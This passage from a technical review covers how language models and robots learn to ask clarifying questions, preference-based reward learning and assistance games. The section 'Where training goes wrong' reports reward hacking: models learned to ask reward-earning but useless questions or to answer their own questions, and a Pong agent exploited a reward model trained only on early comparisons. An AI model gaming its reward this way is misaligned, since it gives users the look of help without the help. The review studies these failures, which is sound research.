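The researchers tested this on factual questions with simulated users. They trained three small open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

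| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Copies examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then learns from judgements of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then learns from how the conversation ends | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging the whole conversation helped all three models, but the figures probably overstate the benefit. Questions improved answers even to requests with only one meaning, from 25.4 to 38.3 with Llama 2. The simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the rest may still have included hints that a real person asking a factual question couldn't give.

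The last three versions in the table always asked. When allowed to choose whether to ask, the models asked 56% to 61% of the time and scored only 24.3 to 29.1. Llama 2's choices between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The model was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be right. The training improved the quality of the questions more than their timing.

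### A robot that searches, asks and fetches

A robot often has to find the candidate objects before it can ask about them. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task called ASK-TO-ACT for training robots to do both. A simulated Spot robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It explores with its camera, and at each step it either uses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the sofa, or asks a yes/no question about an object's appearance, location or size.

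The researchers trained a small model that takes in images and text, LLaVA-OneVision, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. A second language model, Llama 3, helped to define the reward. It received a full description of each home and the target object, and listed the subgoals and all the efficient sequences of questions. The reward for each step is

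r = 10S + 2.5G + U/K − 0.05X − 0.01.

S is 1 if the step completes the task, G is 1 if it completes a subgoal, and U is 1 if it asks a useful question. If four cups of different colours stand on one table, "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward, but "Is it on the table?" doesn't, because all four are. K is the fewest questions needed to identify the object the user wants, and X is 1 if the robot has exceeded its question budget, which is normally K.

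The next table gives results in new homes, first with familiar kinds of ambiguity and then with harder ones, such as three or four similar objects where training had only two. The number in brackets is the number of questions the robot asked divided by the number it needed to ask.

| Method | New homes | New homes and harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complete written map, worked examples | 96.2% (2.3) | 94.7% (1.9) |
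| GPT-4o, map of what it has explored, worked examples | 61.8% (3.2) | 49.2% (2.2) |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% (1.9) | 19.8% (1.1) |
| Small model, copies successful runs | 48.2% (1.5) | 34.1% (0.8) |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% (2.6) | 65.2% (2.5) |
| Same, but unable to ask | 33.7% (0) | 22.4% (0) |
| Picks one of the candidates at random | 37.3% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o, now an old model, did very well when it had a complete map, so its main difficulty was finding the objects. The trained robot did far better than any other method that had to explore, but its success rate fell by about 25 percentage points when tasks required more questions than its training tasks did.

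The reward for useful questions was essential. With a reward only for finishing the task, the robot never succeeded, presumably because it almost never earned the reward by chance. With rewards for subgoals but not for questions, it asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed in new homes but succeeded only 34.9% of the time, no better than picking at random.

The robot with the full reward also asked too many questions, probably because the penalty for them was small. Each surplus question lowers the reward by 0.05, plus 0.01 for the step, while finishing the task adds 10, so the robot would have to ask more than 160 surplus questions to cancel out one success. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained separate robots with larger question budgets, and these succeeded more often but asked even more surplus questions.

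### Learning from a teacher that knows the preferences

Patel and colleagues developed a way for a model to learn from a well-informed teacher without also learning not to ask questions. In their method, Reflection-DPO, a student model first attempts a task. At each step, a teacher model that has read the user's preferences gives the action it would take. Suppose the student is about to serve plain cereal and the teacher would add almonds. The student then sees both actions and writes a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's, such as whether the user wants any toppings.

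The student tends to write a question even when nothing is missing, so the method checks whether each one is useful. If x is the history of the task, a the teacher's action and q the question, it computes

Δ = P(a | q, x) − P(a | x),

the increase in the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action once the question is included. If Δ is large enough, the training data records the question as the right move. Otherwise it records the teacher's action, unless the student finds that action very unlikely, in which case the method drops the step. If the student already prefers the teacher's action, no question is necessary. DPO then trains the student to prefer the recorded move over its original one.

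About 37% of the training examples were questions. In the earlier breakfast results, the model trained with DPO satisfied 43% to 44% of the preferences and asked nearly ten questions per task. A model trained only to copy the same recorded moves, without DPO, asked 2.9 questions and satisfied about 35%. STaR-GATE, which trains a model on the best third of its own attempts, did no better than the untrained model and asked two questions per task, perhaps because even its best attempts contained few questions to learn from.

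Reflection-DPO sensibly asked more questions when more preferences applied, but a typical task involved only five or six preferences. Patel and colleagues attribute the extra questions to the lack of a penalty for asking.

### Learning to move without forgetting how to ask

The robots in these two studies used ready-made movements, but *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined dialogue with direct control of a real robot arm. Its 2-billion-parameter planner was trained on 1,150 synthetic dialogues to label an instruction as ambiguous and ask about it, or label it as clear and either act or refuse. A second network, trained on 410 demonstrations by people controlling the arm remotely, turns the clarified instruction and camera images into movements.

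The order of training mattered a great deal. When the researchers kept adjusting the planner while the arm learned to move, the planner lost its ability to ask and the robot failed every trial. They therefore froze the planner after the dialogue stage and trained only the movement network and a small adapter between the two. This version put fruit on a plate successfully in 93% of trials. Without the adapter, the signals for "apple" and "peach" were almost identical, so the arm couldn't tell them apart.

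Over 11 tasks with 20 trials each, the full system succeeded 82.7% of the time, starting from instructions such as "Put the fruit on the plate". A system with a planner 36 times as large and a separately trained controller reached 78.2%, a difference of ten trials out of 220. When the researchers halved the lighting in a block-stacking task, the full system succeeded 80% of the time and the other system 22.5%. The test instructions came from the same four types as the training dialogues, so the results don't show whether the robot would recognise a new kind of ambiguity.

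### Giving credit to a single question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces everything in the better ones. If an agent asked one useful question and one pointless question and then succeeded, GRPO would reinforce both questions equally. Two methods from September and October 2026 assign credit to individual questions. Researchers have tested both methods only on text tasks, not on robots.

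The first is CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. It asks how much the user's reply helps a separate, frozen copy of the model to predict the right answer y:

credit = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the credit is log 3, or about 1.1. The method multiplies this by 0.3 and adds the result to the reward for that question. A second term gives the agent 0.3 for asking about a request that annotators labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one.

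The main test used questions about financial tables, such as a request for a figure that doesn't mention the year.

| Training | Answer score (0–1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Adds credit for each question | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Adds the reward for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
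| Adds both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so roughly three-fifths of the requests that the full version asked about were clear. A Gemma model trained in the same way asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, so this problem isn't inherent in the method. All the results come from single training runs.

As the mug examples showed, an informative answer doesn't always improve the outcome. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore estimate a question's value by trying the task with and without it. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, they run the agent several times after asking about z and several times after letting it carry on as it likes. The value of the question is

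g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where h is the conversation so far, Q is the average result after asking and V the average result otherwise. For example, if an agent books a suitable flight in 80% of runs after asking about the arrival deadline and in 50% without asking, the question is worth 0.3.

This is close to the value of information, but the earlier formula assumes that the agent makes the best use of the answer, while CLEAT measures how much value this particular agent gets from it. That value can rise as the agent learns to use answers, or fall as it learns to act without them, so CLEAT keeps measuring it during training. A small "controller" network learns to predict the values. At run time, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

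With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, which included travel planning and customer service. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next best method, but several of its other leads were no larger than the variation between runs. Freezing the controller early lowered the score in all six settings where the researchers tried it. Training has to replay the same conversation many times with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but nearly impossible with a person.

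### Where training goes wrong

Constant questions can annoy people and also make answers worse. In the financial test, an untrained model scored 0.177 when a prompt made it ask first every time and 0.312 when it answered directly. In the breakfast kitchen, a model had to ask before every action, and some of its 22 questions were about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

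Models can also ask too little, even after training on good examples. The CIGAsk model that only copied examples never asked anything, although all of its roughly 1,300 training conversations included clarification. A model can learn to ask and then partly stop. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a model to identify objects in text-based shopping conversations, where some requests required several questions. By copying an ideal questioner, the model learned to ask about every ambiguous request and no clear ones. In one of five runs of further training with GRPO, it stopped asking second questions.

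Models may also learn to ask questions that earn reward without helping anyone. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for when to ask but none for the content of each question. It asked about as often as the full version, but its answers after asking scored close to zero. When the model being trained, rather than its frozen copy, graded the questions, the overall score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. Some models wrote a question and then answered it themselves instead of waiting for the user.

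A better grader can reduce this problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about software tasks, with rewards for seeking information that affects success and that users can realistically provide. The model matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. But the judge was a language model, and its judgements may differ from those of the people who have to answer.

A model can ask a useful question at the right time and still give a wrong answer. In one set of results in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen model chose correctly between asking and answering 94% of the time, but its final answers were right only 35% of the time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that most earlier tests score only parts of the process, such as whether a model detects ambiguity, so they don't measure whether it asks, uses the reply and stops at the right time.

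Evidence of transfer to new situations is mixed. CLEAT had the highest average score in two environments it hadn't trained on, though by small margins. CIGAsk asked about only 9.4% of requests in NQ-Open, a set of real search queries that it hadn't trained on. Zhang, Knox and Choi report that annotators found about 56% of the queries in that dataset ambiguous, so the model was probably missing many cases where it should have asked, although Li and colleagues take the low rate as a sign of healthy restraint.

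### Training compared with deciding at run time

If a method decides at run time whether to ask, the designer can adjust it immediately when questions become more of a burden by changing one number. Training tends to fix the balance between the benefit and burden of a question in advance. Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that a model trained by copying makes the same decisions however burdensome a question is, and Ramrakhya and colleagues had to train a new robot for each limit on the number of questions.

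Trained models usually run faster. REVOIR simulates 25 answers before each decision, while CLEAT's controller scores the possible questions directly. Ask-to-Clarify's small planner resolved ambiguous instructions about as well as a carefully prompted model 36 times its size, and it responded faster.

Direct comparisons of trained and untrained methods give mixed results. On the breakfast tasks, REVOIR satisfied more preferences than Reflection-DPO without any training. On travel planning, CLEAT scored 63.7%, against 49.2% for a run-time rule based on the value of information. The first comparison used a 70-billion-parameter model and the second a 4-billion-parameter one, so perhaps only large models can estimate the value of a question without special training. The two approaches also work together. CLEAT still scored 59.5% on travel planning with its controller switched off, so most of the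 improvement came from the trained model.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy froze a trained model that writes questions and answers, and trained only a small network to choose between asking and answering. The network received a list of the objects that still fitted the user's replies, and in more than 99% of cases it followed the rule of asking as long as more than one object remained. A programmer could have written that rule directly, but only because the game supplied a complete list of candidates and a user who always answered correctly.

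## Learning a reward function by asking for comparisons

Several of the training methods above rely on judgements of which of two replies is better. In a comparison query, a person makes the same kind of judgement about a robot's behaviour, such as whether it should carry a mug quickly, or slowly and upright.

### From a choice to a belief about rewards

People don't always pick the option they like better, especially when the two are close. The usual model therefore makes the better option more likely but not certain. If behaviours A and B have total rewards R_A and R_B, the chance that the person picks A is

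P(A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

This is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the person picks the first behaviour 73% of the time, and if they are 5 and 1, 98% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. So the robot can't learn from comparisons alone whether the person likes both behaviours or just dislikes one of them less.

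Most robotics studies assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whose weights the robot has to learn. Suppose the features are speed and steadiness. The fast way of carrying the mug scores 2 for speed and 1 for steadiness, and the slow way scores 1 and 2. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to the person caring only about speed (weights of 1 and 0) and only about steadiness (0 and 1). If the person picks the slow way, the robot applies Bayes' rule. Someone who cares about speed would make that choice 27% of the time, and someone who cares about steadiness would make it 73% of the time, so the probability that the person cares about steadiness rises to 73%. A second such choice would raise it to 88%. In practice, the weights can take any value in a range, and the robot represents its belief with a large sample of possible weights.

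### The same model at scale

RLHF uses this choice model to train neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. The agent acts and learns to earn more of the predicted reward. At the same time, people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is a neural network, so nobody has to list the features. The method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a huge difference in reward gives the better clip only a 95% chance of being chosen.

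The simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one game, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run.

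To choose its questions, the system trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the value of information. On some tasks, the method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

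It was important to keep asking for comparisons throughout training. When people compared clips only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. People hadn't seen this behaviour in the early clips, so the reward model hadn't learned to score it badly. Language models later learned from similar comparisons, which may be one reason they seldom ask clarifying questions.

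### When the top-scoring question teaches nothing

A robot that learns from one person can't ask for thousands of comparisons, so robotics researchers have put more work into choosing them well. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential early method called volume removal. It was meant to learn reward functions for behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or driving aggressively.

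In volume removal, the robot starts with a belief that assigns a probability to each possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. The total falls below 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and asks the question it expects to remove the most volume next. In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues found that volume removal learned the reward function faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

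Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the method has an odd flaw. If p(a) is the overall chance of answer a, the expected volume removed is

1 − Σ_a p(a)².

For two options, the highest score is 0.5, which a question gets whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. A comparison between two identical behaviours therefore gets the highest score, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

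To fix this, they use expected information gain. For a comparison, it equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the person's own uncertainty about which option to pick. A good question has a high first term and a low second term. The table assumes two equally likely kinds of person, who lean towards opposite options.

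| Behaviours in the comparison | Chance that each person picks their preferred option | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Slightly different | 73% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| Clearly different | 95% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these three questions. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot knows only that its speed should be between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking someone to compare 4.9 and 5.1 would divide the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal often works in practice because the highest-scoring question is hard to find, so the computer usually picks one with a lower score that happens to be more useful.

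### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two methods in four simulated settings, with 100 randomly generated reward functions in each. The information gain method learned faster in all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

They then ran studies with 15 people in two of the simulations and 12 people with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every setting. In both simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end of the simulations, people saw one behaviour based on each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this test with the real robot because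 working out the best movements would have taken too long.

People can also be allowed to answer "about equal". With the settings in this study, the model predicts that someone who assigns the two options rewards of 2 and 1 will pick the first 50% of the time, the second 12% of the time and "about equal" 38% of the time. In simulation, allowing "about equal" reduced wrong answers with both methods.

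The paper also gives a stopping rule, under which the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds the penalty for asking it. In the earlier example with four mugs, a robot that looked only one question ahead guessed too early. That problem is less likely here because several questions together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. However, the proof compares lists of questions fixed in advance, so continuing may still be worthwhile if one answer can reveal which question to ask next. Because the rule measures benefit in bits, the robot can also keep asking about weights that don't affect its behaviour.

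### Asking why

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds a feature query, which asks the person which feature was most responsible for their preference. The robot assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest effect, where a feature's effect is its weight times the difference in its value between the two options. With seven features, as in the paper's driving simulator, this second answer could add at most 2.8 bits.

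Ten people trained a simulated car twice, once with 20 ordinary comparisons and once with 20 that included a feature query. They then compared the two learned driving styles in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature queries 74% of the time. This shows that the extra answers are useful, but not that they are a better use of the person's time, because each comparison with a feature query required two answers instead of one.

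In a small pilot study, feature queries also seemed to make people's choices more consistent. When two options differed in reward by 1, people picked the better one an estimated 83% of the time with ordinary comparisons and more than 99% of the time with feature queries. Basu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the feature-query method picks behaviours that differ in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

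They also found that the robot learned better when simulated users could skip feature queries they were unsure about. But it learned much less when it took possible skips into account in choosing what to ask. This surprised them, and they suspect that volume removal, the method they used to choose questions, works poorly with a model of the user that includes skipping.

### Learning only what changes the behaviour

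Different weights can lead to the same best behaviour. A robot with only one sensible route to the kitchen doesn't need to know exactly how much the person dislikes noise in the hall. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use this fact to choose comparisons. Each option they show is the best path for some plausible set of weights. For each possible pair, they calculate how much worse the first path would be if the second were the right one, and the reverse. They add the two results and multiply the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights, so a pair scores highly if both paths could well be right and following the wrong one would be a serious mistake.

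They compared the regret method with information gain in three simulations, running each 200 times. In a simple driving task with four features, the two did about equally well. In a navigation task with 18 areas the user might want the robot to use or avoid, the regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With information gain, the path was still about 15% worse than the best one on average after eight questions. The regret method's questions were also at least as easy to answer. In the simple driving task, simulated users answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% for information gain. This is to be expected, since two paths are easy to compare when confusing them would lead to a much worse path.

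Wilde and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users with randomly drawn preferences, so some of these users wanted the car not to follow the road. The method also has to find the best path for any set of weights, which is often difficult.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid that step. The designer first chooses a measure of how alike two reward functions are, such as whether they rank a set of behaviours the same way. The robot then asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions as alike as possible on that measure. With the ranking measure, it can ignore differences in the weights that don't affect the ranking.

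The behaviours in the ranking can also come from the place where the robot will work. In one test, the system learned where to hold a spoon from comparisons made with one model of robot arm, then used the reward function on another. In a second test, it learned to judge writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that carry over to new settings. All the answers were simulated. The designer also has to know roughly where the robot will work, which may be a reasonable assumption for a household robot.

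The same distinction separated information gain from the value of information for clarifying questions.

### Showing the person what the robot has learned

People can also learn about the robot from its questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative comparison might be between a movement close to the table that stacks the dishes properly and a high one that doesn't stack them at all. The person could reasonably conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

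Their robot scores each question by

information gain + λ × b_H(z).

Here z describes what the robot would do now and how sure it is about each feature, and b_H(z) is the probability the person would assign to that description after seeing the question. The designer sets λ, which controls how much weight is given to keeping the person informed. In the dish example, the robot would show two movements that both end with a proper stack but differ in height on the way. As the robot learns more, the first term shrinks, so its later questions mainly show the person what it has learned.

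In one experiment, ten people taught a real robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, people never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. With the combined method, they typically stopped after about six. In a second task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this with the combined method but not with the purely informative questions.

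An earlier study with ten other people found no significant difference in how well the two robots' final behaviour matched what people wanted. A sample that small could miss a moderate difference, but in simulations with 100 users the two methods also learned at about the same rate. The results fit the experiment with Simon, in which teachers judged the robot's progress more accurately when it asked questions. They also suggest that the most efficient question for the robot can waste the person's time by leading them to keep teaching after the robot has learned the task.

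### Robotics work since 2025

Recent methods look for better behaviours to compare. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, point out that a robot's usual surroundings may not offer an informative choice. If the safe route is also the fastest, comparing routes can't reveal whether the person cares about safety or speed. Their method therefore generates new surroundings. It also draws several possible reward functions from its belief, finds the best route under each, and offers those routes as the options. It learned rewards better than earlier methods in a grid world and on real street maps. *CRED* (2026), a later version of the paper, still uses information gain to choose among the comparisons.

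*SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips in which a robot arm moves in clearly different ways, so that people can compare them easily. Keeping a belief over all the parameters of a neural network is difficult, so *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains the reward network on a few initial comparisons, finds the few directions in which the parameters changed most during training, and keeps a belief over only those directions. Each new answer then requires only a small update, so the robot can use its belief to choose the next question, as it would if the reward were a simple weighted sum.

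*Asking Smarter Questions* combines comparisons with what the robot has learned from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows the robot how to carry coffee and consistently avoids the laptop, but pays little attention to the distance from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance from people, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which favours those that differ in distance from people. It also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. An ordinary method would treat the demonstrations as equally good evidence about both features, then use its first questions to correct what it had wrongly learned about distance from people.

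In simulation, the corrected belief improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the ordinary method. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanation each improved the result significantly, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot gets the list wrong.

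Focusing on one feature has a disadvantage too. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, results with explanations improved at first and then declined, because the answers never showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also said they weren't sure how much priority to give the feature. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

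### Clarifying questions and comparison queries side by side

Information gain works the same way for both kinds of question, whether the possibilities are mugs or sets of weights. The main differences are in how the robot uses the answers.

| | Clarifying question | Comparison query |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot asks | Before or during a task | Usually during training |
| What it asks about | The outcome the person wants this time | Which behaviour is better in general |
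| How long the answer stays valid | Usually until the task ends | Until the person's tastes or the surroundings change |
| Who answers | Usually the person who gave the instruction | The user, or paid raters on behalf of many users |
| What a wrong answer costs | One failed or repeated task | Little by itself, but consistent errors affect every later task |

Most of the people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task. That works for a backflip, because most people agree on what a good one looks like. It would work badly for a request for "the mug", because a contractor doesn't know which mug a stranger wants. A reward function based on many people's answers can penalize spilling coffee, but the robot would still need to ask its user which mug to bring.

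A wrong answer to a clarifying question also has a different effect from a wrong comparison. If someone says "blue" when they mean red, the robot brings the wrong mug once. If they pick the wrong clip in one of 700 comparisons, the effect is tiny, because the model allows for some mistakes and the other answers outweigh this one. But if all the raters prefer clips that look good for one second and end badly, more answers will only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong reward. The person who wanted the mug notices the mistake when the robot brings it, but the raters may never see the behavior their answers produced.

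Lasting preferences can also change. In the dish-stacking experiment, one of the ten participants changed their mind several times within a session, so it wasn't clear when their robot was ready. A robot that treats old comparisons as permanently valid can't follow such changes. It could give older answers less weight, but then it would have to ask more questions.

### When an answer about one task also updates a lasting model

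The two kinds of question overlap when the robot remembers the answer to a clarifying question. Suppose it asks "Which mug would you like?" and hears "blue", this time with no chance of mishearing. The answer settles today's task and is also weak evidence about what the person usually wants. The robot might consider two possibilities equally likely: that the person chooses the blue mug 80% of the time, or that they pick one of the three mugs at random. One answer of "blue" raises the probability of the first from 50% to 71%, and three in a row raise it to 93%.

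After those three mornings, the robot estimates a 77% chance that the person will want the blue mug the next day. In the earlier mug example, with a penalty of 1 for interrupting, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 93% sure, so it should still ask here. Even perfect knowledge of the person's habits would only raise the estimate to 80%. A lasting model makes some questions unnecessary, but it can't replace asking what the person wants today. If the person can easily correct a wrong guess, though, 77% may be enough to skip the question.

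Some of the systems described earlier already ask such mixed questions. The answers APRICOT collects about where groceries go in the fridge would still be useful next week, and so would the preferences in the breakfast tests. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* names what it doesn't understand, as in a clarifying question, but uses the answer to update a lasting reward function.

When a robot remembers answers, a misunderstanding can also affect later tasks. The person may have asked for the blue mug only because the red one was dirty, or wanted the robot to move slowly because a child was asleep. If the robot stores the answer without the reason, it may keep bringing the blue mug or moving slowly when the reason no longer applies. A feature query could help, because an answer like "because the child is asleep" shows when the preference applies. But the feature queries that Basu and colleagues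 tested accept only features from a fixed list, so the list would need to include whether a child is asleep before the robot could use that answer.

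## Assistance games: asking and acting under one policy

A robot can learn a reward function from comparisons, usually before it starts work, or ask questions during a task, such as which mug to bring. An assistance game treats learning and acting as one problem. The person and the robot share a reward function that only the person knows, and a single policy decides when the robot should ask, watch or act.

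### One reward function that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game as

⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S, T and γ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor, as in an MDP, except that the next state depends on both the human's and the robot's actions. A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R gives the reward for each state and pair of actions under a goal θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal. At the start, only the human sees θ. Both then act at every step and receive the same reward.

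In this definition, asking a question is one of the robot's possible actions, and no rule requires it. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, it gains from learning θ, and it should ask whenever the value of information exceeds the penalty for interrupting the person. The robot shares that penalty, so it has no reason to ask more than the person would want.

The person also has a reason to teach. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches someone do a task and infers their reward function, assuming they act as they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting this way is often a poor way to teach. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from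 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| The person makes | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | Paperclips are worth more | 90 paperclips | 47.84 |
| One of each | The two are worth about the same | 50 of each | 51 |

Someone working alone would make two paperclips. Making one of each instead lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

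Fern and colleagues had already proposed a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant doesn't know the goal of the person it is helping. Because their model treats the person as part of the environment, the person has no reason to teach the assistant that goal, although the assistant still has a reason to learn it.

### From a game to a POMDP

If the designer has a model of how the person acts under each goal, the game becomes a POMDP for the robot alone. The goal is the hidden part of the state, and everything the person does or says is evidence about it. Flo, the nursing-home robot, already used a POMDP of this kind. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a method that solves such a game approximately, with a language model standing in for the user.

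Planning is harder without a fixed model of the person, because each side's best behaviour depends on the other's. In general, finding the best joint plan for two agents with private information can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because only the goal is private. They imagine a coordinator who tells the robot what to do and the person what to do under each possible goal. The coordinator faces a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so three possible mugs would triple the number of states. The best behaviour for both sides then depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about the goal.

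This problem is still hard because the coordinator has far more actions to choose from than the robot alone. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot agree on their plan in advance, which someone unpacking a new robot won't have done.

### One policy or two modules

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, compares this single policy with a robot that has two modules. The first module learns what the person wants and passes on a reward function, or a belief over several. The second acts to maximize that reward.

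In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and then add it.

A robot with separate modules for asking and baking can't make this plan, because neither module can both ask questions and bake. Shah says that alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't solve the problem. While acting, the robot would still plan as if it would never learn anything more, so it might finish an apple pie just before Alice walked in.

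A robot with a single policy also asks only about what matters to its plans. A module that only learns Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide in some unlikely emergency. All three answers would reveal something about her preferences, but only the first is likely to affect what the robot does. The robot with a single policy can postpone the question about the emergency until one seems more likely.

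A robot in an assistance game can also learn from ordinary behaviour during the task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A robot that learns first and acts later could watch her bake one pie and then help with the next.

The best argument for learning rewards separately is that it is practical. A robot following the ideal single policy would have to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update all of them after everything she does. Shah acknowledges that this is intractable and says the paper describes what an ideal agent would do, not how to build one. A separate reward function is also easier to test before a robot acts on it, and many robots can share it.

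Simpler methods can provide some of the same benefits. Wilde and colleagues' regret method learns a reward function first, but it still favours questions whose answers affect the robot's path. A simple rule could even handle the pie: the robot would carry out the steps that all the likely goals share, then ask. The argument for a single policy is therefore strongest where no simple rule fits, such as when an early step would suit two of the goals but spoil the third.

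Shah also distinguishes between how designers train a system and how it behaves afterwards. RLHF could in principle train a robot that makes the crust first and asks about the filling later, so the argument doesn't rule out human feedback as a training method.

### Networks that learned to ask and help

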